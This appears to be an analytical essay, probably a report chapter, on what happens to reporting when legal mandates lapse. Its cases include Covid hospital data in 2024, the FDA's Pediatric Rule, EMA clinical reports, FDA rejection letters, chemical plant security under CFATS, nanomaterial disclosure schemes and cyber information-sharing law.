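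### What partial reporting did to national figures

In early September, the one-third of hospitals still reporting had 5,357 Covid patients. Dividing by 0.33 gives a national total of about 16,000, but only if the hospitals not reporting averaged as many Covid patients as those that were. The CDC warned that the voluntary data might not be representative.

Trends can be wrong too, even when they are calculated only from hospitals that report every week. Suppose a country has 50 large city hospitals and 50 small rural ones. All of them report in April, but by July only the city hospitals do. If the virus reached the cities early and is now spreading in the countryside, the reports could show admissions falling while rural admissions rise.

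| | Weekly admissions in April | Weekly admissions in July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 large hospitals | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| 50 small hospitals | 200 | 500 | +150% |
| All 100 hospitals | 1,200 | 1,400 | +17% |

A careful analyst knows that the large hospitals used to have five-sixths of all admissions, so she scales their July figure up from 900 to 1,080. She concludes that admissions have fallen by 10 per cent, when they have risen by 17 per cent. Her adjustment fails because it assumes that admissions at the two groups still move together, and the small hospitals no longer report the data that would reveal the error. A random half of the hospitals, 25 of each kind, would have had 600 admissions in April and 700 in July, which is the correct increase.

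Changes in who reports can also look like changes in illness. If ten of the large hospitals now stop as well, the reported total drops from 900 to 720 even if the number of patients has not changed. The error would be worse if hospitals stopped reporting because they were overwhelmed, since the figures would then fall as the epidemic grew.

In the summer of 2024, the share of Covid tests that were positive peaked in mid-July in the federal region that includes California and at the end of August in the region that includes Minnesota, according to *Respiratory Virus Activity*, a CDC review by Silk, Prill and colleagues. Minnesota was missing from the hospital data throughout that time. The absence of one medium-sized state could not distort the national trend much, but the same problem would arise wherever hospitals in late-peaking areas had stopped reporting.

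When the mandate ended, the CDC changed the source of the hospital figures on the home page of its public Covid tracker, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Hospitals no longer required to report COVID-19 data* (2024). The page switched from national counts of admissions to rates per 100,000 people from COVID-NET, a network of more than 300 hospitals in 98 counties across 13 states. The CDC says the network covers about 10 per cent of the population.

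A third of the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals is about 2,000, over six times as many as COVID-NET has. COVID-NET is still better for tracking trends, because it covers a fixed set of counties with known populations, so its results don't depend on which hospitals choose to take part that week. But it can't provide figures for most states or show officials where beds are running short. The CDC also left hospital data on influenza out of its reports for the rest of the season, according to Axios' *Turning point* (2024).

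Researchers can also estimate national totals by using a model to extend COVID-NET's rates to the rest of the country. They tested that model against the hospital reports from 2020 to 2023, when nearly every hospital submitted them. They could not check it this way in the summer of 2024.

### Why most hospitals stopped

Weekly Covid admissions had dropped to a record low of 5,615 by the time the mandate ended, compared with 150,650 at the peak, according to KERO's *Hospitals no longer have to report COVID-19 hospitalization data, CDC says*. Hospitals might reasonably have thought the reports no longer mattered. The virus returned that summer, and Silk and colleagues found that 17.9 per cent of tests were positive in the week ending 10 August, the highest share in the year after the mandate ended. Jetelina put the share of hospitals reporting at 38 per cent ten days later, and BNO News put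 it at 33 per cent in early September. If low case numbers had been the main reason for stopping, some hospitals should have started again by then. This evidence isn't conclusive, because hospital admissions stayed below their winter peak.

The work involved is a better explanation. In ONC's survey, 28 per cent of the hospitals that reported capacity did so entirely or mainly by hand, compared with 3 per cent for vaccination records. Having reported before saves a hospital little work when a clerk has to type in new figures every week. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that officials hoped for data even from hospitals that were short of staff. When the mandate was about to return, hospitals called it burdensome and asked CMS to delay enforcement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals push back on new rules to report capacity, COVID data*.

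Nursing homes provide a check on this explanation, because they report to the same network. *Coverage with Influenza, Respiratory Syncytial Virus, and COVID-19 Vaccines* found that in November 2024, 93 per cent of them reported how many residents had received the latest Covid vaccine. Only 59 per cent reported the same for influenza and 52 per cent for RSV, both of which were voluntary. The homes that volunteered were similar in size to the rest, so a shortage of staff in small homes can't explain the gap. Almost all of the homes were already sending in one vaccination figure, so the others should have taken little extra work. Even a little extra work seems to be enough to stop many organisations from reporting when nothing happens to those that don't.

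Hospitals also had good reason to expect the mandate to return. In *COVID-19*, a notice to members of a hospital association dated 21 May, Lugo (2024) announced both the end of the mandate and a proposal to restore it on 1 October. On 2 August the CDC told hospitals that it would return on 1 November. A permanent repeal would therefore probably have left fewer than four in ten hospitals reporting. However, the August announcement had no visible effect on the share reporting, and the missing states returned only when the new form was available or about to be.

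Concealment is a less likely motive here than for most safety reports. The number of Covid patients in a hospital depends mainly on how much of the virus is circulating nearby, so a high figure hardly reflects badly on the hospital. Hospitals also faced little outside pressure to keep reporting, because once the government stopped publishing how complete each hospital's reports were, patients and journalists could no longer look up which ones had stopped.

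## Drug studies and trial data when requirements fell away

In October 2002, a federal court struck down a rule that required American drug companies to study certain medicines in children. Another law still rewarded companies, often handsomely, for many of the same studies, whereas hospitals gained nothing by continuing to report in the summer of 2024. Congress restored the requirement in December 2003, so for more than thirteen months companies could earn the reward but were not required to do the studies.

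The rule also required more than the mandates on quarterly results and Covid admissions. A company knows its own sales and a hospital can count its patients, but nobody knows how a drug affects children until somebody pays for a trial, so if companies stop running trials, they have no results to disclose.

### The Pediatric Rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine for the uses its manufacturer has tested. Doctors may then prescribe it for other patients, and for decades they gave children drugs tested only on adults, often in smaller doses. But body weight is a poor guide to the right dose. Trials of the epilepsy drug oxcarbazepine showed that children aged two to four who weigh under 44 pounds need twice the adult dose per pound of body weight, according to GAO's *Pediatric Drug Research* (2007), a review by Congress's auditors.

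Manufacturers had little reason to run trials in children. Children are a small market for most drugs, and recruiting them and obtaining their parents' consent is hard. These trials can also bring a greater risk of lawsuits, partly because the time limit for suing works differently for children, according to *Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003* (2003), the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' report on the bill that later restored the requirement.

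The FDA had tried gentler measures first. A 1994 rule, described in the Federal Register (1998), required manufacturers to check whether existing data supported advice on use in children. If the data were insufficient, manufacturers could comply without new studies by printing a statement that safety and effectiveness in children "have not been established".

The FDA issued the Pediatric Rule in December 1998, and it took effect the following April. The rule required companies to study every new drug or biological product, such as a vaccine, in children unless the FDA waived the studies. The agency could waive them if they were impractical, if the product was probably unsafe or ineffective in children, or if it offered them little benefit and few would take it. It could also let a company finish the studies after the product had gone on sale for adults. The FDA could require studies of products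 already on the market only if it showed that the lack of information could put children at significant risk. If a company refused to comply, the agency could seek a court order and fines.

### Why the court struck it down

An association of physicians and two advocacy groups brought the lawsuit that ended the rule. The case was unusual because no drug company joined as a plaintiff, although drug companies bore the cost of the mandate. The FDA repeatedly told the court that manufacturers were not complaining.

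The issue in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin* (2002) was whether Congress had given the FDA the power to make the rule. Judge Henry Kennedy accepted that the rule might well be better policy than the law Congress had passed, but an agency has only the powers Congress delegates. Courts look more closely when an agency interprets a law in a way that enlarges its own authority.

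The FDA relied partly on its control over labels. By law, a label is misleading if it omits important facts about a drug's customary uses, and children customarily took many of these drugs. Kennedy called the question close but decided against the agency, because power over labels did not clearly include power to order new trials and the rule mainly affected new drugs, which have no customary use yet.

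The FDA also cited its duty to check that a drug is safe and effective under the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in its labelling. It argued that a label could "suggest" use in children even while disclaiming it, because doctors were known to prescribe such drugs to children. Kennedy held that a label does not suggest a use that it specifically disclaims. He added that the FDA's reading would let it regulate any unapproved use that a manufacturer knew to be common. He quoted David Kessler, who as head of the FDA had told paediatricians in 1992 that "we're stuck" if a company sought approval only for adults.

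Finally, Congress had already passed laws in 1997 and January 2002 that let the FDA request studies in children and reward companies for doing them. Kennedy ruled partly on the basis that a compulsory scheme was incompatible with this voluntary programme, which remained in place after the ruling.

In the committee's report, six senators disputed the ruling. They argued that children, like women, are one of the groups expected to take an approved drug, so testing a drug in children is not testing it for a new use. But the government decided in December 2002 not to appeal. HHS (2003) explained that litigation would probably take years and that new legislation would be faster.

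### Six months without competitors

The reward is called pediatric exclusivity. The FDA sends a company a written request that describes the studies it wants and sets a deadline. Often the company has proposed the studies itself. If it carries them out as requested, the FDA keeps generic copies of the drug off the market for an extra six months, whatever the studies find.

The extra protection covers all sales of the drug, including those to adults, so its value depends on the drug's total sales. Suppose a set of studies costs $12 million and generic competition would eliminate 80 per cent of a drug's profit.

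| | Annual profit before generic competition | Profit saved by six more months | Gain after paying for the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with large sales | $300 million | $120 million | $108 million |
| Drug with small sales | $20 million | $8 million | −$4 million |
| Off-patent drug with generic competitors | none left to protect | $0 | −$12 million |

A company would study only the first drug, even if more children needed the other two. An off-patent drug, which has lost its protection from generic copies, normally has no exclusivity left to extend.

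Returns have often been large. Li and colleagues estimated them for nine drugs. The Hospitalist reported that the median cost was $12.3 million per request and the median net benefit was about $134 million, with results ranging from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of more than $500 million.

### What the reward and the rule each produced

From April 1999 to March 2002, companies submitted 404 applications that fell under the Pediatric Rule. The FDA fully waived pediatric studies for about 138, leaving about 266 that needed studies in at least one age group. By 5 June 2003, 129 applications included complete or partial information on use in children. The FDA credited 67 of these to the rule alone, because exclusivity had played no part and the drugs were not primarily for children.

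In a debate printed in the Congressional Record (2003), Senator Mike DeWine read out an earlier count with a similar split. By March 2001, companies had submitted 94 applications with information on children. The FDA credited 48 to the rule alone and 45 to exclusivity.

On these figures, companies had no reward for continuing about half of the studies once the court ended the mandate. That estimate may be too high, because the 2001 figures come from the government's defence of the rule in court, and by June 2003 the FDA wanted Congress to restore it, so the agency had an interest in giving the rule credit. Some companies might also have done the studies anyway, for instance to sell more of a drug for use in children.

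The two programmes also covered different products. Biological products did not qualify for exclusivity, so after the ruling their makers had no legal duty to study them in children and no reward for doing so. A company that had already earned exclusivity for a drug generally could not earn it again when it later sought approval for a new use, or when studies in older children showed that newborns needed a separate study.

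GAO's figures on the FDA's written requests from 2002 to 2005 show how much the reward mattered.

| Type of request | Requests | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-patent drugs, first requested before 2002 and reissued | 146 | 125 | 21 (14%) |
| On-patent drugs, first requested in 2002–05 | 68 | 48 | 20 (29%) |
| Off-patent drugs | 16 | 1 | 15 (94%) |

Companies agreed to study 81 per cent of the on-patent drugs and only one of the 16 off-patent drugs. Compulsion can't explain much of this difference. Senator Edward Kennedy told the Senate that the FDA had never used its power under the Pediatric Rule over drugs already on sale. Congress later gave the agency a similar power by statute. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested Government Approved* reports that Senator Hillary Clinton said in 2007 that the process was so complex that the FDA had never used this power either.

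The comparison is an imperfect test of the reward, because off-patent drugs also bring their makers less money and only 16 requests covered them. By the end of 2005, companies had completed studies for 59 of the 173 requests they had accepted, and the rest were still under way.

The reward may also have become less attractive to companies. They declined new requests about twice as often as reissued ones. FDA officials told GAO that the drugs studied in the early years were more likely to be the most profitable or the easiest to study, and that the agency sometimes asked for more extensive studies than companies wanted to do. Companies also now had to pay a fee when they submitted results, and this fee reached $767,400 in 2006.

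Public and charitable money paid for only some of the studies that companies declined. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, funded studies for seven of the 15 off-patent drugs. For on-patent drugs, the FDA referred nine of the 41 declined requests to a foundation that raised private donations, but the foundation had funded none of them by the end of 2005. Studies for six of the nine would have cost at least $43 million, and the foundation was raising about $1 million a year for this purpose.

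### The gap between the ruling and the new law

The FDA warned Congress that more than 300 studies would be lost unless the new law also covered applications made under the old rule. The agency had allowed companies to finish 192 of these studies after approval. Mark McClellan, the head of the FDA, said in March 2003 that the agency lacked "a full set of tools" to get the testing it needed.

The figure of 300 was a forecast based on the assumption that companies would abandon every study they no longer had to do. The official counts are not enough to calculate what share of the studies companies continued. The count of 129 applications dates from almost eight months after the ruling, and the FDA gave no matching figure for October 2002. GAO's figures combine the gap with the periods before and after it.

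Companies also had good reason to expect the mandate to return. Soon after the ruling, the biotechnology trade association BIO told its members in *Court Decision Invalidating FDA's Pediatric Rule* that supporters in Congress would very probably try to write the rule into law. In December 2002 the government publicly asked for such a law, and in March 2003 a Senate committee approved a bill. The version it sent to the full Senate would have taken effect from 17 October 2002, the day of the ruling.

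Congress' *Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003* (2003) became law on 3 December. The final text, printed with the House debate in the Congressional Record (2003), applied retroactively to applications submitted from 1 April 1999, when the old rule took effect. If the FDA had allowed a company to submit a study later, the law extended the deadline by the length of the gap between the old rule and the new law. A company that had stopped work in October 2002 therefore still had to complete its study, though it was now behind any company that had continued and was ahead of schedule.

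The retroactive clause protected the studies, but it also makes the gap a poor guide to what happens when a mandate is withdrawn permanently. Companies had reason to continue their trials because they would have had to restart any they stopped. The hospitals that stopped sending Covid data in 2024 had no such incentive to keep reporting, because nobody was going to ask them for the missing weeks.

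From 2003 to 2006, the FDA approved more than 372 drugs and biological products, and the law restoring the duty led to 63 label changes, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The figures don't show how many of these changes came from studies companies had begun under the old rule. The FDA's records were still a problem years later, and GAO's *Pediatric Research* (2011) called for better tracking of products studied under the two laws.

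### What happened to unfavourable results

The FDA grants exclusivity whatever the outcome, so a company has no financial reason to avoid a study that may turn out badly for its drug, as long as the reward exceeds the cost and any sales it might lose. Many studies did turn out badly. Five studies failed to show that the migraine drug sumatriptan was safe and effective in children, and doctors had reported strokes and loss of vision in some children who took it. Children with one kind of tumour deteriorated faster and died sooner on the cancer drug irinotecan. Both findings went onto the labels.

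Of the 52 drugs that earned exclusivity under the 2002 law by the end of 2005, 45 had label changes as a result of the studies. To earn exclusivity, companies had to send full results to the FDA, and the FDA had to approve the label, so companies did not have to volunteer this bad news to the public.

The information sometimes reached doctors slowly. For 18 of the 45 drugs, the FDA took between 238 and 1,055 days to approve the new label after companies submitted their results, mostly because it needed more data, which companies took up to a year to supply. The reward for doing the studies did not depend on how quickly companies agreed a new label.

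### European clinical reports after 2018

In Europe, by contrast, companies continued to submit their studies to the regulator, and only publication stopped. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the European Medicines Agency was to publish the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. These reports describe a trial's methods and results in far more detail than a journal article does. Companies removed personal data and commercial secrets from the reports, and the agency put the edited versions online. In the first year, from October 2016, it published reports on 50 medicines.

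The agency suspended the policy in December 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. New reports stopped appearing, except those on Covid vaccines and treatments during the pandemic. Publication resumed in stages from September 2023, beginning with medicines containing new active substances.

Companies could have published the reports themselves during those years. Many large ones already shared trial data through platforms such as Vivli and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. To use one, a researcher typically submits a proposal, waits for a panel to approve it and signs a data use agreement. Successful applicants may get more than Policy 0070 offered, including anonymised records of individual patients. But a doctor or journalist who just wants to read the report on a new drug can't do so this way, so the platforms were at best a partial replacement.

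Canada's regulator also began publishing clinical reports in 2019. For medicines sold in both places, this remaining mandate could fill some of the gap.

### What companies disclose about rejected drugs

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For many years it generally kept these letters confidential, and companies had no specific duty to publish them. Securities law forbids listed companies to mislead investors but doesn't require them to repeat everything the FDA tells them. The letters therefore provide a rare measure of how much adverse information companies disclose when they have a choice.

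Peter Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared them with companies' press releases in a 2015 BMJ study. They divided 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 into 687 statements about the drugs' shortcomings, then checked whether the press releases contained matching statements.

| | In the FDA's letters | Matched in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
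| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. The figure of 14 per cent gives minor and serious statements equal weight, so on its own it could exaggerate how much companies concealed. The result for deaths is harder to excuse because deaths are among the most important facts about a medicine.

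Companies were much more open about the need for a new trial than about the reasons behind the FDA's decision. A trial is expensive and delays a drug by years, so investors will eventually find out, and a company that conceals the need for one may face a lawsuit. Outsiders are less likely to discover the FDA's reasons.

These disclosures also show a limit of unraveling. Most of the companies announced the rejection, but an investor who didn't know how many objections a letter contained could not tell how many the company had left out.

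The study suggests how little companies might disclose in the long run after a mandate is withdrawn, once any habits formed under it had faded. It doesn't measure the effect of a withdrawal, because companies had never been required to publish the letters.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters, most of them about drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 recent ones, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and said it would release new letters promptly after sending them. Companies can still choose what to put in a press release, but investors and doctors can increasingly compare the release with the FDA's letter.

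## Chemical plant security reports after the 2023 lapse

The US government stopped receiving security reports from chemical plants when the law requiring them expired in July 2023. The agency in charge closed the website plants used to report, so even willing companies had nowhere to send the usual forms. The lapse therefore doesn't show what share of companies would have kept reporting voluntarily, but it is the clearest case in which the government also stopped accepting reports when a mandate ended. Europe's medicines agency, by contrast, still received clinical reports after it stopped publishing them.

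### How plants reported

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which date from 2007, were meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them where they were stored. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ran the programme.

The rules list more than 300 "chemicals of interest", with a threshold quantity and concentration for each. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Process*, a plant that came to hold a threshold amount had 60 days to fill in an online survey called a Top-Screen. The duty depended on the chemical, not the industry, so it also applied to paint makers, farm suppliers and drug companies. Waterworks, some port facilities and military sites were exempt.

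CISA used the survey to decide whether the plant was high-risk, based mainly on the amount and concentration of the chemicals it held. It placed each high-risk plant in one of four tiers. The plant then had to assess its weaknesses and submit a security plan that met 18 standards on things such as fences, access to restricted areas, computer security and background checks. An inspector visited before CISA approved the plan, and inspectors were supposed to return every two years. CISA could order a plant to follow its plan if it didn't.

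All of this information was confidential because a list of badly guarded chemicals would be useful to a terrorist. Only people who had completed CISA's training could see the reports. Outsiders could not see who was reporting, so unraveling could not work.

### One senator's objection

The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. The Senate was about to leave for its summer break and could pass the bill in time only if no senator objected. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected on 26 July, and the programme's authority expired.

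In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2023), Paul argued mainly that "every company has a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals". Before the September 2001 attacks, he said, the owner of a $100 million plant had to insure it, and the insurer required a fence. He added that the rules kept small firms out of the market, and that big businesses often like regulation for this reason. He told Bloomberg Government that "nobody will notice" the lapse, because plants would not tear down fences they had already built (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*).

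He also offered to let the bill through if the Senate attached his own measure, which would have required checking new bills for overlap with existing programmes. Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat leading the effort to renew CFATS, refused because the measure was unrelated and other committees had concerns about it.

The companies that paid to comply with the mandate wanted to keep it. Peters listed Dow, BASF and Brenntag among the supporters of a longer extension, along with associations of chemical makers, distributors, refiners and fertiliser producers. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, said in *ACC Welcomes Senate Bill to Save Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2023) that renewal would provide "regulatory certainty". Paul's point about big businesses may explain some of this support, but several of the associations also represented small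 companies. The programme also checked companies' staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, a service they could not get elsewhere.

Paul was probably right that plants would keep their fences. In *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the Congressional Research Service said that plants might well keep their barriers, lights and cameras. It added that these need trained people to monitor them, and that owners could cut those jobs if they found them too expensive.

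But a company's interest in protecting its property does not cover everyone else's losses. A thief who takes a few drums of a chemical costs the owner very little, even if the contents could kill people in another city. That interest also gives the owner no reason to report. A plant can guard its chemicals well without telling the government it has them, and the government then can't know which plants are guarding theirs badly.

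The reporting requirements that remained after CFATS lapsed did not give CISA a substitute for the Top-Screen. Its officials later said that they had no means of collecting the information needed to identify high-risk plants. Paul had complained about duplication, and in 2021 GAO, the congressional auditor, had found that six of the eight other federal programmes it compared with CFATS had some overlapping requirements for certain plants. Many chemical plants also still had to report to pollution inventories.

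### The closed portal

CISA took the reporting portal offline, along with new user registration and the training required to use it, citing the lapse of its legal authority. A union official told Bloomberg Government that inspectors learned on the first day that they could not process reports or deal with emails about the programme, and that upcoming inspections were off.

| Step | Before the lapse | After the lapse |
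|---|---|---|
| Report of chemicals held | Compulsory, through the portal | Portal closed |
| Risk rating | CISA rated each plant that reported | No new reports to rate |
| Security plan | Compulsory for high-risk plants | Plants could follow their plans or drop them |
| Inspection | Every two years | Advisory visits on request, mostly cut in 2025 |
| Watchlist check on staff | Compulsory for high-risk plants | Not available through CISA |

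Hospitals that no longer had to report Covid admissions in 2024 could still use every method of submission, and a third or more kept reporting. The number of chemical plants filing Top-Screens fell to zero, but this does not show how many would have continued if they could. Almost a dozen trade groups wrote to the Senate that September asking for the programme to be restored, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Urges Congress to Reauthorize Key Chemical Security Program*. They promised that their members would keep investing in security "to the best of their knowledge and ability".

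A company that still wanted to report could also use CISA's general scheme for accepting voluntary information about critical infrastructure, though the Congressional Research Service noted that the scheme was not specific to chemical security. The purpose of a standard form was to let CISA compare plants with one another, and it could not have done that with letters from a few conscientious companies.

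Four months after the lapse, Kelly Murray, who was in charge of chemical security at CISA, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that the agency no longer had an accurate national profile of where dangerous chemicals were. Murray estimated that at least 200 new facilities had acquired chemicals that needed better protection.

If new facilities kept appearing at that rate, there would have been almost 1,900 of them by September 2026. Most might not be dangerous enough to matter much. CISA had rated about 8 per cent of the more than 40,000 facilities it screened as high-risk, and the same share of 1,900 would be about 150. But nobody knows which ones they are, and CISA would not have found them even if every plant that used to report had carried on doing so.

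The other losses officials announced were also projections. CISA had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them, so Murray concluded that hundreds of gaps had gone unnoticed. The head of DHS told senators in October that the department had missed more than 450 inspections, and by the six-month mark it had missed over 900, according to 3E's *Amid Security Concerns, Chemical Industry and Government Unite for CFATS Reinstatement*. These numbers measure what inspectors would have done and don't show whether plants relaxed their security. The officials who gave them were campaigning for renewal.

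### GAO's review in 2026

Just after the lapse, Mark Green, then chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said he had asked GAO to study what ending the programme might do. "I guess we'll find out this way," he added. GAO published a review of chemical security on 8 September 2026 but could not measure the effect of the lapse.

GAO's *Chemical Security* reports that in 2023 the United States had about 45,000 facilities that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, and that CISA had rated about 3,200 of them, or 7 per cent, as high-risk under the old programme. As of June 2026, CISA had not assessed how the programme's end had affected the industry's security. Its officials relied instead on experts and on threat information from other agencies.

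GAO asked for the old inspection and enforcement records, but CISA no longer kept them in a form that auditors could readily review. GAO also judged them too unreliable to use because nobody was maintaining their quality. Researchers have therefore lost the baseline as well as the later reports, and even if Congress restored the mandate, they would struggle to show whether plants had become less secure during the lapse.

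Companies and officials complained most about losing the watchlist check. Companies can look into a worker's credit or criminal history, but only the government can search the watchlist. CISA began checking staff at the highest-risk plants in December 2015 and extended the checks to all high-risk plants in 2019. DHS told GAO that it had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list.

Murray estimated in 2023 that plants had made decisions about some 36,000 employees in four months without a check, and that CISA would probably have found a suspected terrorist among them. Thirteen matches in 500,000 is one in about 38,000, so one match among 36,000 employees is a reasonable guess. A match means that the government suspects a link with terrorism, but not necessarily a plan to attack the plant.

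The checks cost CISA about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar for each person. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer them to plants on a voluntary basis. DHS refused, citing legal and privacy problems and the resources it would need. CISA officials had also told GAO that they could not predict demand, because a voluntary service might attract far more plants than the 3,200 that once had to use the checks. So an agency may turn away information that companies want to give it, partly because it can't predict how many will volunteer.

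### The loss of staff and trusted contacts

In September 2024, fourteen months after the mandate lapsed, the two CISA divisions that did most of the work on chemical security still had 214 of their 224 posts filled. A year later, after the government had encouraged federal employees to resign, they had 52 of 207 posts filled. The later count excludes people on leave who were due to depart by the end of 2025. Congress could have restarted the programme in 2024 with most of its staff in place, but by late 2025 CISA would have needed to hire and train new staff.

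Companies told GAO that they had lost contacts they trusted at CISA. These contacts had known individual plants well, and company staff had felt able to discuss weaknesses with them candidly, without fear of a penalty. Such openness is unusual with a regulator that has enforcement powers. Companies no longer knew whom to call. One said that its contact had once brought together police, firefighters, social workers and a railway company after an illegal campfire spread to a plant's fence, and that it would not have known how to arrange this itself.

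GAO interviewed only six companies, three trade associations and the industry's coordinating council, and warned that their views might not be typical. It chose companies partly because they belonged to the council, were near its auditors or were recommended by CISA, and all of them had to be willing to talk. At least two of the associations and one of the companies, Brenntag, had lobbied for the programme's renewal. Firms that welcomed the programme's end or had stopped guarding their chemicals were unlikely to be in the sample. The interviews are good evidence of how the relationship between CISA and cooperative companies broke down, but they can't show how common the problem was.

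### Advice in place of an inventory

After the lapse, CISA directed companies to ChemLock, a free, voluntary programme it had started in 2021. ChemLock offered visits from security advisers, training, guidance and practice exercises to any site with dangerous chemicals. It did not require plants to report which chemicals they held, and Murray called it "in no way a replacement" for CFATS.

Owners who ask ChemLock for advice already recognise that they may have a problem. The old survey also reached owners who had never thought about terrorism, because the law applied to anyone with enough of a listed chemical. ChemLock therefore gave CISA little chance of finding the plants that most needed help. GAO's report gives no figure for how many plants used ChemLock, so it is impossible to say what share of the 3,200 high-risk plants did.

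CISA's voluntary guidance also depended on the mandate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency had used compulsory incident reports to keep that guidance up to date. Without them, its advisers would increasingly rely on old information.

ChemLock then shrank too. By 2026, CISA had ended most on-site assessments but still offered training and guidance. The government's 2026 budget request proposed phasing out the programme along with the chemical inspectors, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). The 2027 request would end CISA's work on chemical security, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Yet in August 2026, DHS cited ChemLock to GAO as one reason a voluntary watchlist check was unnecessary.

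### What companies volunteered about nanomaterials

CISA could have kept the portal open and invited plants to report voluntarily. Two earlier voluntary schemes suggest how many companies with no habit of reporting would have taken part. Both covered nanomaterials, which have structures less than about 100 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Materials can behave differently at this size, and regulators in the 2000s knew little about the risks. In both schemes, an agency had a procedure for collecting the information and pressed companies to take part.

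The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. The EPA asked companies to submit existing information about their materials within six months, and separately invited them to help produce new test data. It approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff promoted the program at over 30 meetings.

By the July deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). By December, 29 had reported on 123 materials, and another seven companies had promised to report. Even if all 29 were among those EPA had approached, the response rate would be under a fifth. Only four companies agreed to help produce new data, and EPA concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

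EPA then compared the reports with two public databases of nanomaterials and products. It identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. The reports covered 28 of these, but described only research for 13 of them. EPA estimated that companies had left about 90 per cent of the individual materials on the market unreported. Coverage may have been somewhat better than this, because the databases included foreign suppliers and products that the law might exempt.

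Most reports described a material's properties, its uses and the company's precautions. Very few included studies of whether it was toxic or what became of it in the environment. Many companies also claimed commercial confidentiality, which limited what EPA could publish. Dow reported three materials and kept the identity of all three secret. A November 2008 list of participants on the web page for EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* includes two companies that withheld their names.

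The missing studies don't prove that companies were hiding bad results, because EPA had asked for existing information and many companies may never have tested their materials. This is an example of Dye's problem. The scheme for producing new data could have settled the matter, but almost no one joined it.

Reporting could also bring legal trouble. The scheme helped EPA find several companies that should have filed compulsory notices for carbon nanotubes and similar materials. EPA counted this as a success, but a cautious company lawyer might have taken it as a reason not to volunteer.

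Britain's scheme attracted even fewer reports. The environment department, Defra, launched it in September 2006 for two years. After about a year it had received nine submissions, seven from industry and two from universities, with none in the latest quarter (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). A government advisory committee partly blamed the guidance and recommended changes. The total was still nine the following May, when Defra was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). By the end of 2008 the total had reached 11.

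Chemical plants that had reported for years would probably have done better than this. They had trained staff, a familiar form and trade associations that supported the programme. The hospitals' record suggests that perhaps a third might have continued. Plants that acquired dangerous chemicals after July 2023 had none of these advantages. They were in much the same position as the nanomaterial companies, so most of them would probably not have reported through an open portal.

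EPA eventually made reporting mandatory, through a rule it was preparing by 2015 and issued later. According to EPA, the rule requires companies to report once on each nanomaterial it covers, including how much of it they make, how people might be exposed to it and any safety data they have. In a September 2024 notice, EPA (2024) cut its estimate of the paperwork by 39,131 hours, partly because companies had sent in fewer reports over the previous three years than it had expected. Some decline is natural when companies have to report only once, so the shortfall doesn't show that they were breaking the rule.

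## Cyber incident and breach reports when federal law recedes

Senator Rand Paul, whose objection ended the chemical security programme in 2023, has since blocked long-term renewal of another security law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The 2015 Act gave legal protection to companies that chose to share information about cyberattacks but, unlike the chemical rules, required nothing of them. When it lapses, sharing becomes riskier for companies, even though no reporting duty ends.

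When a legal duty to report ends, the companies most likely to stop are those that never wanted to report. Willing companies may also stop, on their lawyers' advice, if they lose legal protection for reporting. For example, a bank that finds a website imitating its login page may want to warn other banks. Sending the warning takes almost no effort, but the bank gains little from it, so even a small risk of a lawsuit may keep it quiet. The 2015 Act did not require reporting, but its lapse could show what happens when a mandate's legal protections end along with the mandate.

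### What the 2015 Act protected

The Act covers indicators, which are technical clues that an attack is coming or has already happened, such as the address of a malicious website. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies can share indicators with the government and each other without antitrust liability, and the Act shields them from other lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Public-records laws don't apply to what they share, but companies must remove personal information from it. The government also can't use the material against a company in regulatory proceedings, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Mondaq's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* adds that companies could share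 without giving up the confidentiality of their dealings with lawyers.

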